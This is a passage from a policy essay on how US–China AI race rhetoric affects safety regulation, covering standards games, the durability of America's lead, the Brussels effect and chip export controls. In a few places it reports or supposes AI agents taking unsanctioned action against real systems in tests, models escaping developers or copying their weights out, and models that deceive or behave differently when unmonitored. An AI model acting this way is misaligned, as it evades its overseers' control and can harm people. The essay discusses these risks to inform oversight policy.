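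|---|---|---|
| A uses A's standard | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| A uses B's standard | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

If both use A's standard, A gets 3 because its companies already follow it, and B gets 2 because it can at least trade easily. The payoffs are reversed under B's standard. With no common standard, each gets only 1. Once both have settled on a standard, neither gains by switching alone. If B abandoned A's standard, for example, it would fall from 2 to 1. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side always does better by defecting.

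The two countries are fighting over which standard to settle on. Suppose A's officials think B will give way with probability *q*. Holding out gives A an average of 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*. Giving way gives A an average of *q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − *q*, because the countries still end up with different standards if both give way. Holding out is therefore better whenever *q* is above one third. If each side thinks there is an even chance that the other will give way, both hold out and both end up with 1. Speeches about certain victory could cause this by making each government too confident that the other will give way.

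The payoffs in this game depend on whose standard wins, not on how strict it is. A gets 3 whether its standard requires a year of safety testing or none. If testing costs A's companies money, a government that cared only about this game would not require it. Officials have a reason to require testing only if they also count the harm it prevents, which the payoffs omit.

The theory also does not guarantee that the technological leader will set the rules. Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that states often agreed on the need for common rules in global communications but not on which ones, and that power determined which were adopted. Daniel Drezner's 2007 work on international regulation stressed the size of a country's home market. Other countries tend to follow when the great economic powers agree, but rival standards can persist when they disagree. Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe showed in 2003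 that organisation also matters. European companies often did well in international standards bodies because their national systems fitted those bodies better than America's fragmented one did.

A country could have the best models and still lose the contest over standards, or win it with second-best models and a large market. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence seems to have recognised this in 2021, because it proposed a coalition of allies to defend international technical standards as well as more money for research.

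### How long a lead lasts

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing, and asks whether dropping safety rules would make a country more secure. He finds that it would only if the lead lasts, the rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. The market branch's claim that light rules are a safety policy depends on all three assumptions. Amodei's argument depends on the lead being lasting and useful, but he does not think that testing would forfeit it.

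For the first assumption, Abiri relies on Stanford's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. During 2024 the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on a set of mathematics problems. America had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

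These scores probably exaggerate the convergence, because two models that get nearly every question right will score about the same even if one can do much harder work. Chatbot Arena votes have less of a ceiling, but they measure which answers people like. The number of months a rival needs to catch up is a better measure, and it still shows a gap. In May 2026, Anthropic put the best American systems "at least several months ahead" of China's, though it called such estimates uncertain. That was 15 months after Abiri's last figure, so the lead had lasted but had not grown into years.

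Rivals catch up quickly partly because training gets cheaper. Abiri reports that a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later. Many developers also publish their models, and researchers take what they know to new employers and countries. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) reports that even Eric Schmidt, the chairman of the 2021 commission, said that algorithms inevitably cross borders. He thought hardware was much easier to control, which is why the capability branch focuses so heavily on chips.

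The best reply to Abiri is that American policy has let China catch up. Anthropic says that Chinese labs stay close by smuggling advanced chips or renting them abroad, and by distillation, or training a model on answers collected from a stronger one. The company thinks America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both. It cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by the Chinese manufacturer Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another study projects that if America tightens its restrictions, it will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

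By Abiri's figure, America already had roughly a tenfold advantage in computing power while the gap was closing in 2024, so an 11-fold advantage is not obviously enough to reopen it, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Anthropic expects computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research that improves AI, because a lab with more chips could run more experiments, find better methods and pull away. This mechanism is plausible, but the forecast of 12 to 24 months comes from a company that wants the policy.

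A lead also doesn't have to last forever to be useful. Anthropic expects AI that transforms economies and armies by 2028, and an advantage that held until then might be enough. Abiri concedes that giving up safety rules might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. Any estimate of how large a lead would be decisive is a guess. Amodei illustrates an overwhelming advantage by comparing a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Three years is longer than the lead Anthropic hopes for, and much longer than the one it thinks America has. But if AI progress speeds up, a one-year gap could come to matter as much as a three-year gap does now.

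Both accounts attribute the gap mostly to chips, money, copying and the movement of people, and only slightly to safety rules. One kind of safety rule, a compulsory security standard like the one Amodei proposes, might even lengthen a lead because it would make the weights of advanced models harder to steal. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, such a theft would make American safety efforts mostly irrelevant.

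### What rules cost developers

Most of Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow companies comes from other industries. The median time American regulators take to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in recent years, as regulators gained more resources and fixed deadlines. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" where companies test new products under supervision, which reportedly cut authorisation time by 40 percent. Abiri also cites research on how environmental rules can push companies into inventions that repay some or all of the cost of complying.

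These examples show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, not that it imposes no burden. The sandbox was faster than the regulator's ordinary process, but not faster than having no process. A 9.9-month drug review is a great improvement, but an AI review of that length might use up the whole American lead. Abiri accepts that rules can be expensive, citing estimates that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs, with small banks hit hardest.

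People who warn against regulation usually cite Europe. The R Street Institute blames the European model of regulation for weak innovation and investment there. Abiri prefers the explanation of the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who gives more weight to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Bradford does not deny that digital rules cost money, especially for small companies. A safety law with a high compute threshold would exempt most of those companies, since it would apply only to developers who can afford enormous training runs.

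China offers more direct evidence, but it is mixed. Since 2023 it has required security assessments before companies offer generative AI to the public. Baidu waited roughly six months for the assessment of its chatbot, ERNIE Bot. Other approvals came faster, with 11 companies receiving theirs within a month of the rules taking effect. By March 2025, regulators had registered 346 services. Abiri uses the Baidu case to show that China is no regulatory "wild west", and it is also his clearest example of a rule that delayed an AI developer.

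Yet Chinese labs closed most of the measured gap with America in 2024, while these rules made assessments compulsory. The comparison has limits, because the Chinese rules mostly cover content and catching up with a leader is easier than staying ahead. Still, their progress is hard to reconcile with the claim that any compulsory check means losing a fast race.

How much a safety rule reduces a lead in AI depends largely on what the rule delays. Suppose a law made developers wait 90 days before release, the longest testing period in the voluntary order that Trump called off. Every model would reach customers three months later, but the delays would not add up if developers could start on the next model in the meantime. They could also use the waiting model for their own research. The lost sales would be large relative to a lead of several months, but the wait could have almost no effect on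 progress in capabilities.

This helps explain why the two branches disagree about testing. Delaying a model's public release hurts a country that wants market share far more than one that wants the strongest model. But a rule that stopped training, or stopped developers from using a model internally, would slow capability gains directly. Such a rule might be necessary for an AI that was dangerous before release.

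Neither Abiri's article nor Amodei's essay estimates how many weeks or dollars a compulsory test of a frontier model would take. Amodei does warn that with a fixed list of requirements, things of little importance would very likely take up 95 percent of a company's compliance work, while the list would leave out some of the largest risks. He says Anthropic has seen this happen several times with its own voluntary policy. The 95 percent figure looks more like an illustration than a measurement, but Amodei now wants binding rules and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the work they require. To address the problem, he proposes limiting the tests to four dangers and making allied countries' standards compatible so that companies don't have to repeat the work.

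Safety rules can reduce a country's lead, but the evidence does not show that they must reduce it by much. A short, well-funded test before release would probably affect the lead less than access to chips or the theft of a model. A slow or poorly targeted test could have a large effect if the lead is only a few months.

### Whether speed adds security

Third, Abiri criticizes the belief that the country that develops advanced AI first is safer. An old idea in international relations supports this belief. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued that peace is more likely when one side is much stronger, because the strong side can get what it wants without fighting and the weak side would be foolish to attack. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, America's overwhelming advantage in AI deters aggression in this way.

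Abiri answers that many of the dangers do not depend on which country is ahead. In the near term he worries about disinformation and cyberattacks. In 2023, for example, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market. His next concern is biological weapons. A RAND report found that language models reduce the knowledge these weapons require. Criminals and terrorists can use an American model as easily as a Chinese one, so a national lead does not stop them. Protection has to come from measures such as labeling synthetic media and testing models before release.

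The best reply is the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. It can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had made those repairs.

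The head start also depended on Anthropic keeping the model from the general public while its partners worked. A company that cared only about speed and market share would have sold it to everyone, including attackers. The episode is therefore good evidence for combining a lead in capability with controlled release, but much weaker evidence for light regulation.

The argument for staying ahead may not carry over from cybersecurity to other dangers. Software makers can repair a bug within days, but Amodei warns that severe biological risks may be harder to manage because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. In the case of loss of control, the first country to build an AI that escapes its developers is also the first to face the danger, and its lead helps only if it has used the time to learn how to control such a system.

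Some researchers argue that this learning requires speed, because they cannot study the failures of advanced models until those models exist. Abiri replies that lack of access is not the obstacle, since researchers with full access to today's models still cannot reliably prevent deception in them. He also cites the biologists working on recombinant DNA, who voluntarily stopped some experiments, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to assess the risks, and resumed under strict containment rules. Decades of research followed without documented harm to public health. But those biologists were not trying to stay ahead of a rival superpower, and a pause is riskier when a rival keeps working.

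A lead can also provoke the rival it is supposed to deter. Abiri warns that a government might act on a rumour that its opponent is months from AGI. *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, shows American officials making plans to attack Chinese data centres as America's lead narrows. China could make similar plans as that lead widens. Whether a large lead calms or frightens a rival depends on what the rival thinks the leader will do, and a promise of "dominance" is not reassuring.

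The capability argument for staying ahead must also show that a government would use its lead to improve safety. Anthropic accepts that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Critics of race rhetoric share this concern, but Anthropic's remedy is to widen the lead. That works only if those in the lead become more careful when they feel secure. In May 2026, Trump did the opposite, citing America's lead over China as his reason for not signing the testing order.

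Aschenbrenner's forecasts had a similar problem. He expected the government to treat AI as a security emergency and take over the leading labs. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that his predictions about computing and energy held up better than those about politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response he expected. Amodei's 2026 proposal would require a company to pass the tests however far ahead it was, rather than rely on leaders choosing to be careful.

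## The view that rivalry can bring safety rules into law

Rivalry has also made rules stricter, and cars are the usual example. California has led the United States on exhaust standards since the early 1970s. Its market was too large for carmakers to ignore, and building every car to its standard could be cheaper than making a dirtier version for the other states. Critics and supporters of the AI race, by contrast, tend to agree that safety rules slow a country down somewhat, and they argue about how much.

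### Trading up

In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel described how strict standards spread through trade, which scholars call "trading up" or the California effect. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, explain why a company that exports to a strict market may lobby for strict rules at home.

In a hypothetical example, suppose an exporter spends an extra $300 on every car to fit the cleaner engines that a foreign standard requires. A competitor that sells only at home avoids this cost as long as the home rules are lax. If the home government adopts the foreign standard, the competitor must fit cleaner engines too and, with no experience of making them, might spend $500 a car. The exporter's $300 disadvantage would become a $200 advantage, which gives it a reason to support the foreign standard at home.

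German carmakers were in roughly this position in the 1980s, because they already built cars that met American emissions limits. This made the German government more willing to press for stricter limits across the European Community. Public alarm about acid rain had started the campaign, and trade then strengthened it.

The pattern also shows up in larger samples. Perkins and Neumayer found that developing countries that export cars and parts to strict markets tend to have stricter exhaust standards. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, studied 129 countries over twenty years and found a race to the top among poor countries as well as rich ones. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, examined American states' overall spending on pollution control from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for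 California".

Trading up may work better for cars than for pollution in general because cars are products that cross borders. Under World Trade Organization rules, a government can turn away imported cars that break its exhaust limits, but it has much less power over a foreign factory that pollutes while making a clean product. AI can cause harm both as a product, as when a chatbot helps a customer make a weapon, and during development, as when a model escapes during testing before anyone has sold it.

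### The Brussels effect and frontier AI

*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) applied Vogel's idea to the European Union and called the result the Brussels effect. In its de facto form, companies follow European rules worldwide because one standard is simpler than several, and no foreign government has to change its law. In its de jure form, other governments adopt similar laws, often because companies that already comply want their local competitors to bear the same costs.

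In Bradford's theory, unlike in the coordination game over standards, it matters which rule is stricter, because a product that meets the stricter rule usually meets the laxer one too and can be sold in both places. Unlike Drezner, she therefore expects the stricter regulator to prevail even when great powers disagree.

*The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) lists five conditions that must all hold. Frontier AI meets some better than others.

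Europe's market is so large that few global companies can afford to give it up, and AI developers want to sell there too. But a developer can profit from a model it never sells in Europe, by using it for its own research or selling it to its own government. This gives it somewhat more freedom than a carmaker.

**Regulatory capacity.** A government needs institutions that can write detailed rules and enforce them. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, almost every body that evaluates AI lacks the power to act on what it finds. Only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, so it is the only one of the twenty that arguably meets this condition.

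Europe has usually been willing to make strict rules, but its commitment looks weaker for AI. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes European leaders calling for a pause in the EU's AI Act because they feared falling behind America. In this case, talk of an AI race worked against strict regulation.

Capital can leave a country with burdensome rules, but consumers rarely do. Developers therefore cannot easily avoid a rule on AI sold to Europeans by relocating, but they can avoid a rule on training by training their models elsewhere. The frontier developers are already outside Europe.

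**Non-divisibility** requires that it be illegal, technically difficult or uneconomic for a company to keep different standards in different markets. For example, two global companies cannot merge in America while staying separate in Europe, so the strictest merger authority in effect decides for everyone.

Whether AI meets this last condition depends on what a rule requires. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and a European rule requires the developer to remove dangerous virology papers from the training data at a cost of $20 million. Training a second, unfiltered model for other markets would cost far more than it saved, so the developer would release the filtered model everywhere. If the rule instead requires a $2 million risk report, the developer can send it only to European regulators.

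Schwab and colleagues report two opposing views of which case is closer to reality. Christoph argued in 2026 that companies can keep the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the safety measures in Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and that the code therefore becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it. They disagree less about catastrophic risk, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. If Europe requires changes to the model and specifies them early enough, its rules could shape what developers do elsewhere.

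Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, also expected some clauses of the AI Act to have more effect outside Europe than others. They thought transparency duties would have only a very weak effect abroad, since a company could add a disclaimer for European users alone. They expected prohibitions generally to have no effect abroad, because a prohibition removes a product from the European market without changing it elsewhere. A European ban on an especially dangerous model could therefore leave it on sale in the rest of the world.

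Few governments have copied the Act so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* points to Peru, which has two AI laws along European lines, and reports that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. This is evidence against the de jure effect. The de facto effect is harder to rule out, because a company could sell the same safer model everywhere without any change in foreign laws.

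Neither form would do much about a model that a developer trains and uses only internally. Access to Europe's market gives regulators leverage over what companies sell there, but a model kept inside an American laboratory is closer to the polluting factory than to the car.

### A race to regulate

Smuha argued in 2021 that governments racing to build AI would also race to regulate it, because the first regulator gains an advantage. If lobbying by exporters spreads the first country's rules abroad, as in trading up, that country's companies will already know how to comply, while companies elsewhere will still have to adapt.

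Smuha also argues that customers will pay for AI they can trust. She cites a Capgemini Research Institute study indicating that consumers are more loyal to companies that ensure ethical AI and are willing to spend more with them. This argument works best for harms that customers suffer themselves, such as a leak of their medical records. Most victims of an engineered pathogen would not be customers of the company whose model helped make it, so customers have less reason to pay for protection against such a pathogen.

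Smuha doubted that AI met the conditions for healthy regulatory competition, partly because governments cannot easily see how well each other's rules perform and companies cannot move cheaply. Most of the rules she surveyed were voluntary guidelines. She also warned that countries seeking common rules could end up with the lowest level of protection that all of them would accept. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, foresees pressure to harmonise rules within groups of like-minded countries, along with conflicts of interest that push countries toward isolation.

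Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, questions whether AI regulation is best described as a contest. He draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's idea of "experimentalist governance", in which several governments face the same problem and none knows the best solution. Each sets its own priorities, watches how the others' rules turn out, and copies selectively. Crum thinks AI fits this description because its risks are so uncertain. He also finds the AI Act mostly procedural and open-ended, which makes it a poor template for a world standard but leaves room for revision as regulators learn.

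Crum treats the two accounts as points on a spectrum, and the fact that there is little documented copying fits his account better than Bradford's. If he is right, safety rules can spread without any government trying to win, and rivalry explains less of their spread. Learning can also lead to weaker rules. The Brussels effect favors the stricter standard, but a government watching others may decide that the country with fewer rules is doing better.

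### The argument from security

Smuha distinguishes the contest to have the most attractive rules from "competition by regulation", in which a government uses rules as an economic weapon against a rival. One of her examples is America's ban on its own companies buying from the Chinese firm Huawei. Such measures are binding and can be costly for the country that imposes them.

Some advocates of AI safety could see rivalry as a way to get safety rules passed. A consumer-protection law has to overcome the objection that it will slow companies down and lose them customers. Officials who believe that an adversary could use a technology against the country are more willing to accept those drawbacks, and they often already have the legal powers they need, such as licensing. A testing requirement might therefore pass as a national security measure even if it would fail as a consumer-protection law.

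Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) describes the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed methods for judging the risks of nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered comparable to the risks people accept in everyday life. He did this during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so a government can set numerical limits on risk while facing a dangerous rival.

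Khlaaf and West think the opposite is happening with AI. No government process has settled how much risk is acceptable, and they accuse developers of using an arms race with China to justify putting AI into military systems under weaker safety standards than older technologies had to meet. Fear of a rival can evidently accompany either outcome. The American controls on AI chips are the best modern test of what that fear produces.

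### Chip export controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to anywhere in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the controls as part of an effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power they need for frontier models.

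The bureau revised the rules a year later. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, it changed the technical limits, required exporters to notify it about certain chips just below those limits, and exempted some chips for consumer products. It also began to consider where a buyer has its headquarters, so suppliers now needed a license to sell to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary in any country.

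The Biden administration's last major step, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms for chips and required licences to export the weights of certain advanced models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reports that the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" while giving access to buyers and countries that accepted safety and security measures. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

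Policy on direct sales to China also changed several times. In April 2025 the administration halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy the earlier limits, and three months later it allowed them to resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would deny licences for certain chips and began to decide case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The conditions include a cap on shipments to China of half the number sold to American customers. Manufacturers must not divert production capacity from American orders, and Chinese buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users.

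US officials approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chips for China from December 2025 to May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show how many chips reached China. All four Chinese companies that a House committee highlighted are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

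The bureau then restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, through a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres already providing that much must obtain a licence within 90 days. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand face new licence requirements because buyers there might pass chips on to China.

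The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. So by late 2026, Chinese companies faced tighter limits on renting advanced chips abroad than a year earlier, but looser limits on buying some of them.

### A hazard or a rival

The chip controls are trade and security measures against a rival, not catastrophic-risk controls, because they depend mainly on how powerful the chips are and who is buying them. A rule aimed at dangerous AI would depend on what a developer was training and how carefully. Under the export rules, a Chinese company that wants a large cluster for medical research may need a licensed supplier, while an American company can use the same chips to train a frontier model without any safety tests.

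The Diffusion Rule came closest to controlling a hazard. It required licences to export a dangerous item, model weights, and offered better access in return for safety and security measures. The Trump administration dropped those provisions but kept the licensing requirement based on where a company is headquartered. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that this requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and still applied.

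Two of the January 2026 conditions, the cap and the protection of production capacity, are industrial policy because they secure supply for American customers. A third, the screening of remote users, is a security measure. None of the three concerns whether the buyer's models could help someone make a weapon or could escape the buyer's control.

Defenders can answer that restraining a rival also reduces a hazard, because limiting the computing power of less cautious labs could delay their release of a dangerous model. This is a reasonable argument for strict controls, but it is hard to reconcile with approving nearly 900,000 chips, or with reversing the H20 decision after three months when the chip had not changed. When a rule's purpose is to manage a rival, officials can relax it to get a trade deal or more sales, even if the danger is the same.

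Still, the controls support part of the security argument. The November rule took effect on the day it was published, with public comments to follow, and it applies to data centres on other continents. American governments of both parties, citing competition with China, have imposed binding and expensive restrictions on some of the country's most valuable companies, but they have not been willing to do the same to make those companies test their models.

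### A danger with no enemy behind it

The most serious objection to the security route is that it covers only some catastrophic risks. Model theft, cyberattacks and biological weapons all involve people who want to do harm, and security agencies exist to stop such people. Loss of control can begin in a country's own laboratories, without an enemy. Preventing it means restraining that country's own developers, and people who describe AI development as a race argue that such restraint helps the rival.

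American policy has mostly followed this division. Trump's June 2026 order, for example, selects models by their cyber capabilities. Yet the danger of losing control of AI is no longer hypothetical. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events in ten test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

A partial reply is that an AI that escaped its developer would probably do many of the things a hostile hacker does, such as breaking into computers and hiding its tracks. A test for hacking ability therefore gives some warning of both dangers. Security that keeps thieves from copying a model's weights also makes it harder for the model to copy itself out. The November chip rule pushes exporters to find out who uses large amounts of computing power in foreign data centres. A government that wanted to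 oversee dangerous training runs would need similar information about every large customer, including American ones.

These tools do less to address how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. A hacking test measures what a model can do on request, but loss of control also depends on whether the model follows instructions, accepts correction and behaves the same way when nothing indicates that it is being monitored. Testing for these behaviors would require another rule. Its supporters could point out that an AI that disobeys its developer is also unreliable in a war, but they would still have to persuade officials to delay American models for a reason unrelated to China.

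## The view that the wording is not the cause, and how to test it

A sceptic would say that all three views so far overstate the effect of speeches. Companies, agencies, courts and parties settle what a law will require, and politicians then describe the result in whatever language is popular. In Washington that language is the race with China, so it turns up in laws that restrict AI developers as well as in laws that subsidise them. On this view, if politicians stopped using it, the duties in those laws would stay much the same.

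### Companies and regulators without speeches

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game that doesn't depend on rhetoric. The government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion. A company that finds the rules too burdensome can also leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China because of its censorship laws.

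A country can end up with weak rules for several reasons. Its government may think the harm is small or that enforcement would cost too much. Companies may also have captured the regulator, so that the rules mostly reflect what they want. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies escaped enforcement of European privacy law by capturing Ireland's privacy regulator, which could happen without an AI race.

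*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises George Stigler's 1971 explanation of why companies tend to win such contests. Suppose a testing rule would cost five developers $100 million each and give 300 million people extra safety worth $5 each. The total benefit would be $1.5 billion and the total cost $500 million, so the rule would be worth having. But each developer has good reason to spend millions fighting it, while hardly anyone will write to a senator over $5.

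Lancieri and colleagues see business interests behind President Trump's January 2025 order and the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress considered that year. In their view, both brought American policy closer to the AI industry's commercial goals. Their game-theory model leaves out race rhetoric, but its governments still compete for investment and strategic advantage. A sceptic can therefore use the model to argue that the rhetoric has no effect, but not that competition between governments has no effect.

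### Institutions and the choice of tools

The United States, China and the European Union all say they need secure supplies of advanced chips, but they pursue them differently. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) traces the differences to domestic law and politics. The United States gives its presidents broad national security powers and has a long free-market tradition, so it prefers export controls to large-scale industrial policy. Business lobbying then limits how far the controls go. China relies on state-led investment, while the EU relies mostly on its member states' own measures as it tries to build a common strategy.

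Bradford and colleagues nevertheless call the usual explanation, which stresses threats and power, "generally correct". They think it explains why governments escalate but does little to predict which tools those governments will choose. This is a large concession for a sceptic, because if rivalry leads a government to restrict trade at all, it affects the content of the rules, even if institutions determine their form. Their evidence also concerns chips, and safety rules for AI developers may follow a different pattern.

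American states shape AI law more than talk of a national race suggests. Wu's *Techno-Federalism* points out that they control contract, tort and licensing law, which largely determine who pays when a product does harm. In China, local governments carry out national AI policies and experiment with their own. Technology companies in both countries increasingly regulate alongside officials. Wu therefore sees the two countries moving toward similarly fragmented systems despite their opposing ideologies, a similarity hidden by the story of democracy against autocracy. But Wu also says the two countries respond to each other's rules, so domestic institutions are not the whole explanation.

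Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam (2025), in *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, examined 147 AI-related laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from the annual defence authorisation acts and applied to national security. Congress may think of AI mainly as a weapon. The pattern may also reflect legislative habit, with members attaching their AI provisions to the defence bill because it passes every year while most other AI bills fail.

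### Two stories in one government

The Internet Governance Project (2026), an internet policy research group, describes two stories behind recent AI policy. In one, AI might escape human control, so governments should slow it down together. In the other, America is racing China and should speed up alone. The two stories conflict, but many people believe both.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 contains elements of each. Its opening section attributes American innovation to the country's refusal to regulate heavily. A later section asks developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and says this does not create a licence. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed compulsory export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside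 the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the ban on 30 June.

A sceptic would point out that the June order praised light regulation, yet the same government imposed a ban ten days later. But the ban sorted users by nationality, regardless of how they planned to use the models. Officials worried only about the hazard would have had little reason to admit every American and exclude every Canadian. Talk of an AI race may therefore influence whom a control targets, even if it doesn't determine whether one is imposed.

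### What each view predicts

The four views lead to different expectations about a law's operative clauses.

| View | What should happen to the clauses | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Race talk pushes safety rules aside | As race talk grows, catastrophic-risk controls disappear, become voluntary or fall to preemption, often while industrial policy expands | Race talk grows, but binding controls survive or spread |
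| Staying ahead is the safety policy | Controls on chips and model theft come first, and tests at home get stricter once the lead is comfortable | A government that believes it has a comfortable lead adds no tests |
| Rivalry can bring in safety rules | Binding controls appear, mostly on dangers an enemy could exploit, and other governments copy them | Security arguments produce only measures against the rival |
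| The wording is not the cause | Clauses change with governments, incidents and lobbying, whatever the wording does | The wording changes, everything else stays the same, and the clauses follow |

The second row fits people who want to lead in capability. Those who want to lead in the market would expect industrial policy and few tests at any stage.

The same law can support both the first and third views. Suppose a government that has never regulated AI requires tests for cyberattacks but not for loss of control. This adds a safety control where there was none, and rivalry may have helped it pass, but the law is narrower than an earlier draft that covered both dangers. Anyone judging the law therefore has to choose what to compare it with first.

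A match between speeches and the clauses of a policy is also weak evidence, by itself, that the speeches shaped the policy. A president who has already decided to deregulate can talk about a race to explain the decision, in which case the policy caused the wording. Dates help only if they record when officials decided, which may be months before they publish anything.

### Other causes of the same changes

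The most obvious alternative cause is a change of government, since a new president brings new officials, donors and beliefs about regulation as well as new speeches. All of these had changed at once when Trump revoked Biden's AI safety order on his first day back in office.

New models can change policy too. DeepSeek R1 gave officials new information about Chinese progress in January 2025, and Claude Mythos gave them new information about AI hacking in April 2026. Officials might have acted on this information without any talk of a race. Incidents usually push policy in the opposite direction from race talk, so if a legislature passes a strict law after agents escape a test, the law doesn't show that the year's speeches about China were harmless. Elections can also change legislators' votes on AI without changing the words they use.

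One of these causes can easily look like an effect of framing. Suppose two parties each introduce 40 AI bills.

| | Bills with race talk | Of these, with safety controls | Bills without race talk | Of these, with safety controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 30 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Party B | 10 | 5 | 30 | 15 |
| Both | 40 | 8 | 40 | 16 |

Across both parties, 20 percent of bills with race talk contain controls, compared with 40 percent of bills without it. But Party A puts controls in 10 percent of its bills and Party B in 50 percent, whether or not the bills contain race talk. The overall gap appears only because Party A uses race talk more often.

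Lobbying money is harder to separate from framing, because lobbyists can use the race argument themselves. If the phone calls in May 2026 changed Trump's mind by appealing to the lead over China, then lobbying worked through framing, and both were causes. A researcher who compared only decisions with equal amounts of lobbying would remove part of the effect of framing too. Even the calls are ambiguous, because Sacks's reported warning was about licensing, and Trump may not have been persuaded by the argument about China that he gave in public.

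### Comparisons that could separate them

One useful test is to compare a single government's decisions under two frames, since the president, party and donors stay the same. June 2026 looks like such a case, but the two frames overlapped, and officials were also reacting to what Mythos could do.

The testing period fell from up to 90 days in the unsigned order of May 2026 to up to 30 days in the June order. Competitive framing was about as prominent in both months, so it can't easily explain the change. Lobbying is a more plausible explanation, though it may have worked through that framing, as in the May calls.

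Researchers can also check whether policy changes when the government changes but the frame stays the same. Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Studying the narrative of US policy towards China*, analysed summaries of 1,504 China-related bills from January 2017 to January 2023. The number rose from 166 in the first two-year Congress to 480 in the second and 858 in the third. Congress stayed competitive toward China on the economy, technology and defence after Biden replaced Trump. Yet federal policy on AI safety changed a great deal between Biden's safety order and Trump's revocation of it, which suggests that the party in power mattered more than the frame.

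That comparison is loose because the bills cover all kinds of issues involving China, from Taiwan to trade, and the data end before Biden issued his safety order. The frame also changed somewhat, as Congress under Biden put more weight on ideology and on working with allies.

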